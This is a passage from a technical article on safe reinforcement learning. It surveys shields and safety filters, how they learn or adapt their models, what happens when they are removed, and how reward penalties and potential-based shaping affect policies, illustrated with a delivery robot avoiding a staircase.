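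The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid world with bombs, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The interval shields kept to the limit. Shields built from single estimates often broke it when samples were few, though they still earned high rewards. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each measurement of safety came from only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to confirm a small violation probability, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the measurements are.

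The proof requires an extra assumption about events that never appear in the data, because 200 trips past the stairs without a fall do not show that a fall is impossible. The designers must know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability of any possible transition. The method also samples every action in every state. In practice this calls for a simulator, since the alternative is to send the real robot past the stairs 200 times, and any error in the simulator passes into the shield.

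### Learning the model on the job

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the agent collect the data while it trains. The designers supply the possible transitions but not their probabilities. By default, the algorithm re-estimates an interval for each probability every 1,000 episodes and computes a new shield that assumes the worst values within those intervals.

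A blocked action produces no data, so its interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it, even if it is safe. To get data on blocked actions, the agent picks a random action 5% of the time and ignores the shield when it does. At the fork, these random choices alone would send the delivery robot down the short route about 25 times in 1,000 episodes, with an expected 0.5 falls.

Little of the guarantee holds during training. The paper compares three methods of estimating the probabilities, and only one produces intervals that contain the true values with a stated confidence after a finite number of trips. The experiments used a different method by default, which needs less data. None of the three methods covers the random actions.

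The experimental results, from 100 repetitions in each of five environments, were more encouraging. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that had the true probabilities from the start. In one task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. The final policy in this task was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 4.0% with the adaptive one, although the average reward fell from about 30 to about 8.

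Results were worse on an aircraft task, where the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes even though the shield's threshold for a single action was 5%. The agent had found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the intervals along it were narrow. Other routes looked more dangerous only because the agent had rarely tried them. The shield therefore kept the agent on the mediocre route, which shows that caution about unfamiliar options can make a policy less safe.

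Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, use no model. Their algorithm, ProSh, works in a constrained MDP. While the agent trains, a neural network called a critic learns to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. As with the robust shield, the agent carries a budget from state to state. If its proposed mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield adds just enough of the action with the lowest estimated cost to bring the expected cost back within the budget.

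The guarantee that remains during training contains the critic's error:

expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the largest error the critic makes for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the extra term is 2. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. To hold the extra term to 0.01, the critic would have to be accurate to 0.00005 everywhere. Nobody can check this without knowing the true costs, and the error is likely to be largest early in training, when the agent most needs protection.

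ProSh did much better in practice than this bound suggests. It was tested on six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. In two running tasks it stayed under the cost limit throughout, and in two circling tasks it did so after a brief initial period. In the other two, where the robot has to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. The accompanying proof that the shield need not reduce the agent's reward covers only deterministic environments, so it does not apply to the delivery robot's staircase.

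### Friction and gravity that change

A model can also be right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, when the robot carries a heavier parcel or the floor is wet. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield for robots whose friction, gravity, mass, damping and inertia change from one episode to the next, with no sensor to report the change. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

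s′ ≈ b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The functions g are neural networks that Kwon and colleagues trained beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes. The robot computes the weights b, a short list of numbers, from its latest movements, so it can adjust to a slippery floor without retraining the networks.

The shield allows for prediction errors by using conformal prediction, which calculates a safety margin from past errors. With 99 past errors and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and accepts those whose predicted states are more than twice the margin away from any hazard. It usually looks only one or two steps ahead.

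Kwon and colleagues trained robots with each hidden parameter drawn from a range of 0.3 to 1.7, then tested them with extra obstacles and values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield, combined with a training objective that discourages unsafe actions, kept violations low and returns high. Some rival methods also had few violations, but their returns were lower. The shield also helped without that objective, though less consistently.

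The theorem behind it is weaker than these results. It bounds the long-run share of steps that contain a violation by

δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε allows for moments when the shield finds no safe action. The experiments use δ = 0.02, at which the bound permits 20 violations in 1,000 steps even if a safe action is always available. The theorem gives no value for ε, and if ε is 1, the bound is also 1. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" where the recorded data cover extreme conditions poorly. They ran all their tests in simulation.

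Bastani's model predictive shield, which simulates a backup policy such as braking, also needs a simulation that matches the real motion exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relaxes this requirement by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The shield still simulates the backup policy, but it predicts a region of likely states at each step instead of a single state. Every region must contain only safe states, and one must lie entirely inside the set of states from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

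Bastani's shield let the delivery robot take a last full-speed step that left only 2.5 centimetres to spare. If the robot's stopping distance were uncertain by 5 centimetres, the new shield would therefore brake one step sooner. The theorem guarantees a high probability of recovery if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, the motion changes smoothly with the robot's state, and the distribution of possible states is close to a bell curve. The smoothness condition could fail at the edge of a wet patch.

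### Wrong perception and hidden state

All these shields rely on the state the sensors report. If the camera mistakes the staircase for flat floor, the shield looks up the wrong state, even if its model is perfect. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a basic limit, since a shield that keeps the agent out of every state marked "collision" still cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly.

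*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to turn each camera image into a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it would permit that action in every state in the set. The paper applies this to a system that guides aeroplanes along taxiways by camera.

Suppose the delivery robot's camera estimates that the stairs are 1.3 metres away, with a prediction set from 1.2 to 1.4 metres. If the true distance is 1.2 metres, one more step at full speed leaves only 1.05 metres, which is too short to stop in. The ordinary shield checks only the 1.3-metre estimate and permits the step, but the conformal shield also checks 1.2 metres and brakes.

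The chosen probability applies to one observation at a time. If each set contains the true state with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, there is only a 36% chance that every set in a 20-step run contains it. At 0.995, the highest level that *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tried in 20-step taxiing runs, the chance is 90%. A missed state does not necessarily cause a violation. Real errors are rarely independent, though, since the same glare can spoil every image. Conformal prediction also assumes that new images resemble those used to set the margin, so its guarantee does not cover a kind of staircase that was absent from those images.

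Even a sensor that works perfectly may not reveal enough. Suppose the delivery robot starts up without knowing which floor it is on, and the stairs are to the left on one floor and to the right on the other. For such cases, Carr and colleagues list every state the agent could be in, given its actions and observations so far. Their shield permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, it can still stay safe from every state on the updated list. The shield would block the robot from turning left or right but let it read a sign on the wall, which shortens the list. In one of their test tasks, an agent fleeing a faster robot could scan the whole grid instead of moving, and it did so when the shield blocked two of its moves.

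This shield needs no probabilities because whether the agent can avoid every violation depends only on which states are possible. Extra transitions in the model are harmless for this purpose, but not if the shield must also keep the goal reachable. The model must then contain exactly the transitions of the real system, because a transition that the real system lacks could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

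Across six grid tasks, an unshielded agent broke the specification in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never broke it. Giving the agent the list of states it might be in, without the shield, did not make its exploration safe, because the list does not show where an action may lead. The tasks had at most a few thousand states, and each shield took no more than a few minutes to compute. Shields for larger problems may be infeasible to compute, because n states can form about 2ⁿ different lists.

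### Risks that add up or lie too far ahead

Even with a correct model and perfect sensors, permitted risks can add up, as they did when the robot passed the staircase in ten steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets out the designer's options in a four-step task in which the total risk must not exceed 0.1. At each step, the agent can choose a safe action A or an action B that carries a risk of 0.1, so it can afford B only once. The shield could treat B at the second step in three ways:

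- It permits B, because the agent can still choose A from then on.
- It permits B only if the agent chose A at the first step.
- It always blocks B.

Always blocking B works here, but in other tasks the same rule can leave the agent with no permitted action even though a safe policy exists. Checking the agent's past choices keeps the total risk within the limit, but it counts risks the agent has already survived. The article's preferred rule permits B, so the agent may choose it at all four steps, which gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

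The gap can be larger still. Heck and colleagues tested shields on a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, with the probability of a violation limited to 0.01. Under a shield that checked the added risk of each action, a reward-seeking agent's violation probability was 0.479, the same as with no shield. Their own shields, which take past choices into account, held it to 0.010 and permitted 79% of the agent's choices, against 77% for a shield that allows no risk. In several other tests, their shields permitted only slightly more choices than the zero-risk shield, or no more at all. These shields require a fully known model, whereas the robust shield, whose violation budget also covers the whole run, needs only intervals.

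A shield can also miss risks that lie beyond its horizon. In a task from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses between a safe road and a slippery one with a higher reward, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same share as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it was never unsafe. But a longer horizon can also reduce the reward. Near the gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, while the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

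### When no safe action is left

Any of the errors above can cause the agent to leave the safe set, where there may be no safe action for a shield to select. For example, if a faulty distance reading lets the delivery robot come within 1 metre of the stairs at full speed, it can no longer stop in time.

Designers therefore have to choose a fallback in advance. It can be the least risky action available or, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests, a fixed manoeuvre such as braking or landing. A fallback may reduce the danger, but it does not keep the risk below the threshold. If no shield can meet the specification even from the starting state, the only practical option is to relax it.

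A shield may rely mainly on its fallback early in training. The cautious adaptive shields did so for the first 1,000 episodes because, without data, every action looked too risky. In the aircraft task, this continued for most of the training. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting how often a shield intervenes and when it fails, since these records can help operators notice that a robot has left the conditions its guarantee covers.

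## Does a shield help learning, and can it be removed afterwards?

A shield prevents most violations during training, so the agent rarely experiences the bad outcomes that would teach it what to avoid. This causes little trouble while the shield stays in place, but it can leave the agent unprepared to act without one.

Agents often learn faster with a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on the hot-water tank. Both found the best policy with or without a shield, but much faster with one. In the maze task that Carr and colleagues used, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so it finds out early that the exit brings a reward. Pranger and Könighofer trained an unshielded agent in a grid world where an adversary chases it. The agent never learned to escape, and its reward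 stayed low. But in the arcade game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield prevented violations without changing the score.

### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge to the best policy in any MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that such a proof still holds with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the shield executes when the agent chooses a in state s. The agent then faces the transition probabilities

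P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

and the reward r(s, φ(s, a)). For the delivery robot at the fork, choosing the short route now leads down the long one and earns 8. The robot doesn't need to know that a shield exists, since it can treat this as a fact about the building.

The argument requires the shield's replacement rule to stay the same over time. The rule may pick a safe action at random, but only with fixed probabilities. The agent must also observe everything the shield's decision depends on. In the tank, the shield stops the agent from closing a valve that opened one second ago, but may allow it two seconds later at the same water level. An agent that saw only the water level would get different results from the same action in what looked like the same state.

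Adaptive shields, such as those that re-estimate their probabilities every 1,000 episodes, break the first condition. Each update may permit actions that were previously blocked, in which case the agent's earlier experience no longer matches its environment. The convergence argument applies only once the shield stops changing.

### What a perfect filter costs

An agent can converge to a bad policy, and will do so quickly if its shield permits only standing still. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the return the agent can eventually reach. Here, an action is safe if it cannot take the agent out of the largest possible safe set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

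Such a filter keeps the agent inside the safe set throughout training, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter in place. If the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, running that policy with the filter gives a return within ε of the best that any policy can achieve without ever causing a violation.

The best return with the filter equals that of the best safe policy. The filter doesn't change a policy that takes only safe actions, so such a policy earns as much with the filter as without it. No filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy, because every filtered policy takes only safe actions.

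A perfect filter therefore lets the delivery robot earn the full 8 from the long route. The robot gives up 1.8 because of the safety requirement, as it would under any other method that met the requirement.

Apart from some technical conditions on the state and action spaces, the theorem assumes that:

- every training episode starts in the safe set;
- the transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards stay within fixed bounds;
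- a perfect filter exists and does not change;
- the same filter stays in place after training.

The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes. It also assumes that the learning algorithm converges on ordinary MDPs, which nobody has proved for many of the neural-network algorithms that robots use.

If the filter is over-cautious, the agent stays safe and still converges, but possibly to a worse policy. Suppose the building has a service corridor that earns 9 and never leads to a fall. If the filter's model cannot rule out a fall there, the filter blocks the corridor and the robot earns 8 instead. More training does not help, because the robot can never try the corridor. Perfect filters are hard to compute for complex robots, so Oh and colleagues approximated them with neural networks, and their filtered agents still matched or beat unfiltered ones in simulation.

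*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to two-player games in which both players restrict themselves to safe actions. Its experiments also show why the filter should be used during training and not only afterwards. Two four-legged robots play a touchdown game, in which each tries to cross the other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Robots trained with a filter won 76.5% of their simulated games. Adding the same filter to four kinds of robot trained without it raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but none of these robots won more than 53.5% of its games.

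In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter late lowered one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that robots that first learned without the filter keep proposing unsafe moves, so the filter keeps interrupting them. *FAITH* (2026), which trains agents with a learned filter, also found that an agent received less reward if it had not trained through the filter.

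### Which action gets the reward?

Suppose the delivery robot chooses the short route, a post-shield sends it down the long one, and it earns 8. The learning algorithm must now decide which action to credit. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four options. With a penalty of 3 for an unsafe choice, they work out as follows:

| What the algorithm records | Value learned at the fork |
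|---|---|
| The chosen action and the reward | Short route: 8 |
| The executed action and the reward | Long route: 8 |
| The chosen action and the reward minus a penalty | Short route: 5 |
| The executed action with the reward, and the chosen action with the penalty | Long route: 8, short route: 5 |

If the algorithm credits the chosen action with the full reward, both routes end up with a value of 8, and the robot has no reason to stop choosing the short one. This does no harm while the shield corrects that choice, but once the shield is removed, the robot may walk past the stairs.

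Crediting the executed action records what happened accurately, but the robot learns nothing about the short route. If the algorithm started with an estimate of 10 for that route, the robot will keep choosing it, and the shield will keep overruling that choice. Because the shield chose the executed action, this option can also disrupt on-policy algorithms, which assume that their data come from the agent's current policy.

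A penalty makes the robot prefer the long route. Alshiekh and colleagues still advise keeping the shield on, since the penalty isn't guaranteed to remove every unsafe action from the final policy.

With a pre-shield, the chosen and executed actions are always the same. The learning algorithm may still need a small change. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action, and after each step it moves that estimate towards

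r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum must cover only the actions a′ that the shield permits in the next state. If it included the blocked short route, with its starting estimate of 10, the robot would overestimate the value of every state leading to the fork. It could never correct the error, because it never takes that route.

### Replacing, projecting or masking

Krasowski and colleagues also compared three ways of keeping an agent's actions safe. Suppose the delivery robot can choose any speed from −1 to 1 metre per second, the shield permits only −0.4 to 0.4, and the robot chooses 0.5.

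- **Replacement** substitutes a permitted speed that need not be related to the robot's choice. It may be a random one or a fixed fallback such as stopping.
- **Projection** substitutes the nearest permitted speed, 0.4.
- **Masking** restricts the agent's choices in advance, as a pre-shield does. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues did this by shrinking the whole range to fit, so 0.5 becomes 0.2. A choice of 0.3, which was already safe, becomes 0.12.

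The robot explores differently under each method. Under projection, it tries speeds of exactly 0.4 and −0.4 far more often than any others, because projection changes every unsafe choice to one of these two. Random replacement spreads the unsafe choices evenly over the permitted range. Masking preserves the pattern of the agent's choices on a smaller scale.

The benchmark had two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Krasowski and colleagues trained five versions of common learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each. No shielded agent caused a violation, but the unshielded agents still did after they had converged. On the drone task, random replacement gave the highest average reward of the three methods and changed the agent's actions less often than projection.

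Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left its optimization problem without a solution. Correcting an action to the edge of the permitted range also tends to leave few safe actions for the next step, so several corrections in a row can quickly shrink the agent's options. Masking was easy to implement and worked well when the agent had a short list of actions. For continuous actions, masking by shrinking the range had mixed results on the drone, and it works only if the permitted region is a box with the same centre as the full range.

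Crediting the chosen action with a reward minus a constant penalty worked best for both replacement and projection. Agents trained this way earned more reward than the average unshielded agent and needed the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, probably because a random replacement is often an action the agent's policy would rarely choose.

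Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement with a penalty as a simple starting point, but their evidence comes from two stabilization tasks, a narrow basis for general advice. In a grid world that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, agents did worse with the penalty. The only agent that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected.

### Playing Snake without the shield

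The shield stayed on in all these experiments. Könighofer and colleagues tested what happens without it in their two-player version of Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples before the opponent does, or by cutting the opponent off and making it crash.

Könighofer and colleagues began with a simple learning agent whose only input was the distance to its next apple. It received 10 points for an apple, 50 for a win and −100 for a loss. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, it never lost through a collision during training. It then won 96 of 100 test games with the shield still in place, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one. They do not make clear whether the second agent had a shield in the test games, so the gap could come from training with a shield, from the shield's protection during the tests, or both.

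Könighofer and colleagues separated the two effects in a larger experiment. They trained neural-network agents for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with a strict shield that blocked any move with a collision risk above 1%, with the strict shield and a 100-point penalty for every blocked move, and with a permissive shield that blocked only moves with a risk above 50% and gave the same penalty. They call a shield that gives penalties an informed shield. It penalizes every move it blocks, even if the agent was not about to choose it.

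They repeated this with two sets of rewards. A cautious agent earned 30 points for each apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, but nothing for cutting off its opponent. It lost 100 points for a defeat or a tie. A reckless agent earned 10 points for each apple and 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to approach the other snake and try to make it crash.

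During training, every shielded agent earned more than the unshielded one. Every 10,000 steps, Könighofer and colleagues paused training and had the current policy play 1,000 games without a shield. In those games, the agents trained without a shield earned more and collided less often than those trained with one. The strict shield's penalties considerably reduced the cautious agent's collisions. The advantage of training without a shield was even clearer for the reckless agent.

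After training, each version of the reckless agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Average reward | Wins with a shield | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

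When the agents played with a shield, they lost only if the opponent finished its apples first, never through a collision. Their wins ranged from 906 to 925, and differences that small could be chance, so in this game a shield during training brought no clear benefit once all the agents had one during play. When the agents played without a shield, the one trained without a shield won 94 to 172 more games than the others. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the games, but luck in training might explain part of it, since Könighofer and colleagues report one final policy for each kind of training.

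The Snake agent trained without a shield had no trouble when given one later, unlike some of the touchdown robots. One possible reason is that the Snake shield acts only at crossings and lets the agent choose among the remaining corridors. The robots' filter can change their leg commands 50 times a second, which leaves a policy trained without the filter much less control.

### Why a protected agent does not learn the danger

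After 1,000 episodes with a pre-shield, the delivery robot has made 1,000 safe trips along the long route and has never taken the short route past the stairs, so its estimate for the short route hasn't changed. If a neural network makes the estimates, the one for the short route may instead reflect other short corridors that turned out to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues note that a blocked action can therefore look like a good alternative.

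Penalties for blocked actions are meant to supply the missing experience, but in Snake they did so only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield penalizes moves that could lead to a collision later, not just the move that causes it. A snake that loses 100 points for trying to enter a corridor never sees the crash that might have happened at the other end. The strict shield also gives the same penalty to a move with a 2% risk of collision as to one that is certain to end in a collision, so the agent learns little from the penalty's size.

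Krasowski and colleagues' good results with penalties are consistent with this. Their agents needed fewer interventions, which suggests that they relied less on the shield, but the shield was still active when the agents made mistakes.

A penalty works better for the delivery robot than in Snake because the robot has only one dangerous choice. It learns to value the short route at 5 and takes the long one. But if the robot keeps learning after the shield and its penalty are removed, it will eventually try the short route again and find that this route earns 9.8 on average. The robot will keep avoiding the staircase only if it stops learning or its reward continues to discourage that route.

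### Preparing an agent to act without a shield

Designers may still have good reason to remove a shield if it is too cautious or needs computing power that is available only during training. Carr and colleagues add that a policy may be easier to verify formally without a shield.

One way to try to make a shield removable is to build its safety constraints into the reward. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used a control barrier function both to filter the agent's actions during training and to add a safety term to its reward. With the trained policy, a humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter. This is more encouraging than the Snake result, but it was shown only on particular tasks and doesn't guarantee that the unfiltered policy is safe.

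**Fading the shield out.** Carr and colleagues kept the shield on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, then either switched it off at once or gradually lowered the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. Averaged over their six grid tasks, agents that lost the shield suddenly committed 1,867 violations during training, all in the last 4,000 episodes, so they broke the specification in almost half of those episodes. Agents that lost it gradually committed only 27. After training, the agents that lost the shield suddenly committed 502 violations and those that lost it gradually committed 5, compared with 1,023 for agents that never had one.

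During the gradual switch, the agent encounters some danger while the shield still prevents most accidents, so the agent can learn from a few violations instead of thousands. It still needs those few violations, and Carr and colleagues suggest the method for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical.

Fading out a shield safely also depends on a reward that penalizes violations heavily. In the maze task, the agent loses 1,000 points for hitting a trap and 1 for a normal step. The delivery robot loses only the 10 points it would have earned, so it would learn to take the staircase route if its shield were faded out.

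**Ending the episode at an intervention.** Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed an algorithm called SAILR whose guarantee covers the policy after the intervention is gone. During training, it works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. SAILR estimates how much this action would raise the risk of a violation, compared with handing control to a backup policy straight away.
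3. If the increase is too large, the backup policy takes over and brings the agent to safety.
4. The learning algorithm records the intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1.

All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an intervention is worse for the agent than any ordinary outcome. An informed shield in Snake also penalizes blocked moves, but the game continues and the agent can still win. Under SAILR, the agent gets no credit for anything that happens after the backup policy takes over. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to avoid interventions, and a policy that never triggers one behaves the same after the intervention mechanism is removed.

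Let π be the policy that SAILR learns, μ the backup policy and π* any policy to compare with. If the learning algorithm comes within ε of the best possible return in the modified environment, then without the intervention mechanism

risk(π) ≤ risk(μ) + ε

return(π*) − return(π) ≤ 2p / (1 − γ) + ε

Here risk is the discounted probability of a violation, and p is the probability that π* would trigger an intervention. The learned policy is therefore almost as safe as the backup policy and earns nearly as much reward as any policy that SAILR would rarely interrupt. The bound is not useful when π* is a policy that always takes the staircase route and SAILR would always stop it.

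The proof assumes that a violation ends all further reward, that the backup policy is very likely to be safe from the starting state, and that the intervention rule meets certain conditions. It does not need a model of the environment. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than standard methods, and its final policies performed well and acted safely without intervention.

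The problem is ε, which appears in both bounds. With γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100. To guarantee that removing the shield adds at most 0.01 to the risk, the learning algorithm would have to come within 0.01 of the best return, or one part in 10,000 of that maximum. Engineers usually don't know the best return, so they can't check whether training has come that close. They can test the finished policy without the shield, but on a real robot this risks the same accidents the shield was there to prevent.

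## What can reward shaping guarantee?

Once a shield is gone, only the reward discourages the agent from dangerous actions. Designers can change the reward in two ways, both called reward shaping. Potential-based shaping guides the agent during training but leaves the best policy unchanged, while penalties for violations can change it if they are large enough.

### Potential-based shaping

The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

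F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If every episode ends in a state with potential 0, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a policy is optimal with the extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. Klassen (2016) sets out the proof in lecture slides of the same title. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

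Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for an agent that receives r + F, so that agent's best return is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The same shift applies to the returns of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

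The theorem also means that potential-based shaping cannot make the delivery robot safe. Suppose the corridor beside the stairs has a potential of −50, every other state has a potential of 0, and there is no discount. The robot loses 50 when it enters the corridor and gets 50 back when it leaves, even if it leaves by falling down the stairs, so the value of the short route is still 9.8. At first the robot learns only about the loss and avoids the corridor. After occasional random trips through it, the robot learns that it gets the 50 back and returns to the short route.

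Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent can get the same effect as shaping by using the potential to set its initial value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience later corrects. A good guess can still prevent accidents during training. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a cart that must balance a pole. If the only penalty is for a crash, all other states look alike to the agent until it has crashed often enough to learn which ones lead to a crash. If the potential falls as the pole tilts, the agent can learn this much earlier. A bad potential can slow learning, but it cannot change the best policy.

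The shaping must give back the same amount of reward however the episode ends. If the designer withholds that amount after a fall, the robot loses 50 units of reward for each fall, and the shaping becomes a penalty for falling.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of shaping preserves the best policy in every MDP. Other changes may still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies which ones. For example, a penalty of 50 for a fall lowers the short route's value only to 8.8, so the robot's best policy is still to take the stairs.

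### What a penalty changes

With a penalty c for each fall, the short route is worth

0.98 × 10 − 0.02c = 9.8 − 0.02c

The long route is worth 8, so it becomes the better choice once c exceeds 90. In general, the penalty must exceed the reward that the agent gives up by acting safely, divided by the risk that it avoids:

c > 1.8 / 0.02 = 90

A smaller risk therefore requires a larger penalty. If the chance of a fall were 0.002, the short route would earn 9.98 before the penalty, and c would have to exceed 1.98 / 0.002 = 990.

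Even with a penalty, the agent will take a risk if the risky option still has the highest expected return. With c = 100, the robot avoids the staircase, but it would take a similar route with a 1% risk, which has an expected return of 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. It would also go back to the original staircase, which has an expected return of 7.8, if building work cut the long route's reward to 7.

For the same reason, a penalty cannot reliably enforce a limit on the probability of a violation. With a limit of 1% per trip, the robot's best policy is the coin toss, which earns 8.9. But the robot will always take the short route if the penalty is below 90, and always take the long one if it is above 90. At exactly 90, both routes are worth 8, so every mixture is equally good, including always taking the short route. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to show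 that penalties are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

The designer can instead penalize the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds its budget. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the shape of this penalty matters. Suppose each fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.01. If the penalty is ρ times the excess, the best policy is exactly the coin toss once ρ is above 90. If the penalty is ρ times the square of the excess, the best policy exceeds the budget by 45/ρ when ρ is large, so it never meets the budget. Both penalties depend on the policy's average cost over many trips, so the designer cannot simply apply them to a single fall.

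### How large must the penalty be?

The threshold of 90 at the fork is calculated from the rewards and the risk, which a designer usually doesn't know. Several papers therefore address how to find a penalty large enough for any rewards within a known range.

The problem is easiest when actions have no random effects. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. In their model, the agent then receives −C at every step for ever. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps before the penalties start, while a safe policy earns at least r_min at every step. The best unsafe return is therefore lower than the worst safe return if

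[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

which simplifies to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this is equivalent to a single penalty of about 11 for H = 10, 173 for H = 100 and 15,000 for H = 500. The penalty grows so quickly because discounting reduces the weight of a distant violation.

Under similar assumptions, Massiani and colleagues proved more generally that some finite penalty, and every larger one, makes the best policy both safe and as rewarding as any safe policy can be. They also showed how much the penalty needed depends on the other rewards. In one example, a satellite has to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. Any penalty above zero was enough when the satellite earned a reward only for reaching its target orbit. But the penalty had to be at least 111 when it earned a reward of 1 for being near the right height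 at any speed, because it could then collect rewards even while moving too fast to avoid a violation.

**Random outcomes.** Massiani and colleagues consider only deterministic systems, though they expect their result to extend to random ones where the agent can still avoid every violation. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as unsafe if its risk is at least p, and every unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula works only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But they also state that q cannot exceed p, in which case no penalty satisfies the formula when rewards are never negative. The extension can work only if safe and unsafe actions differ clearly in risk. Otherwise, two actions can differ very little in risk but a lot in reward, so no single penalty always favours the safer one.

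Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build this gap into their formula. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends and a violation ends it immediately. Their minmax penalty replaces the reward for a violation with

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

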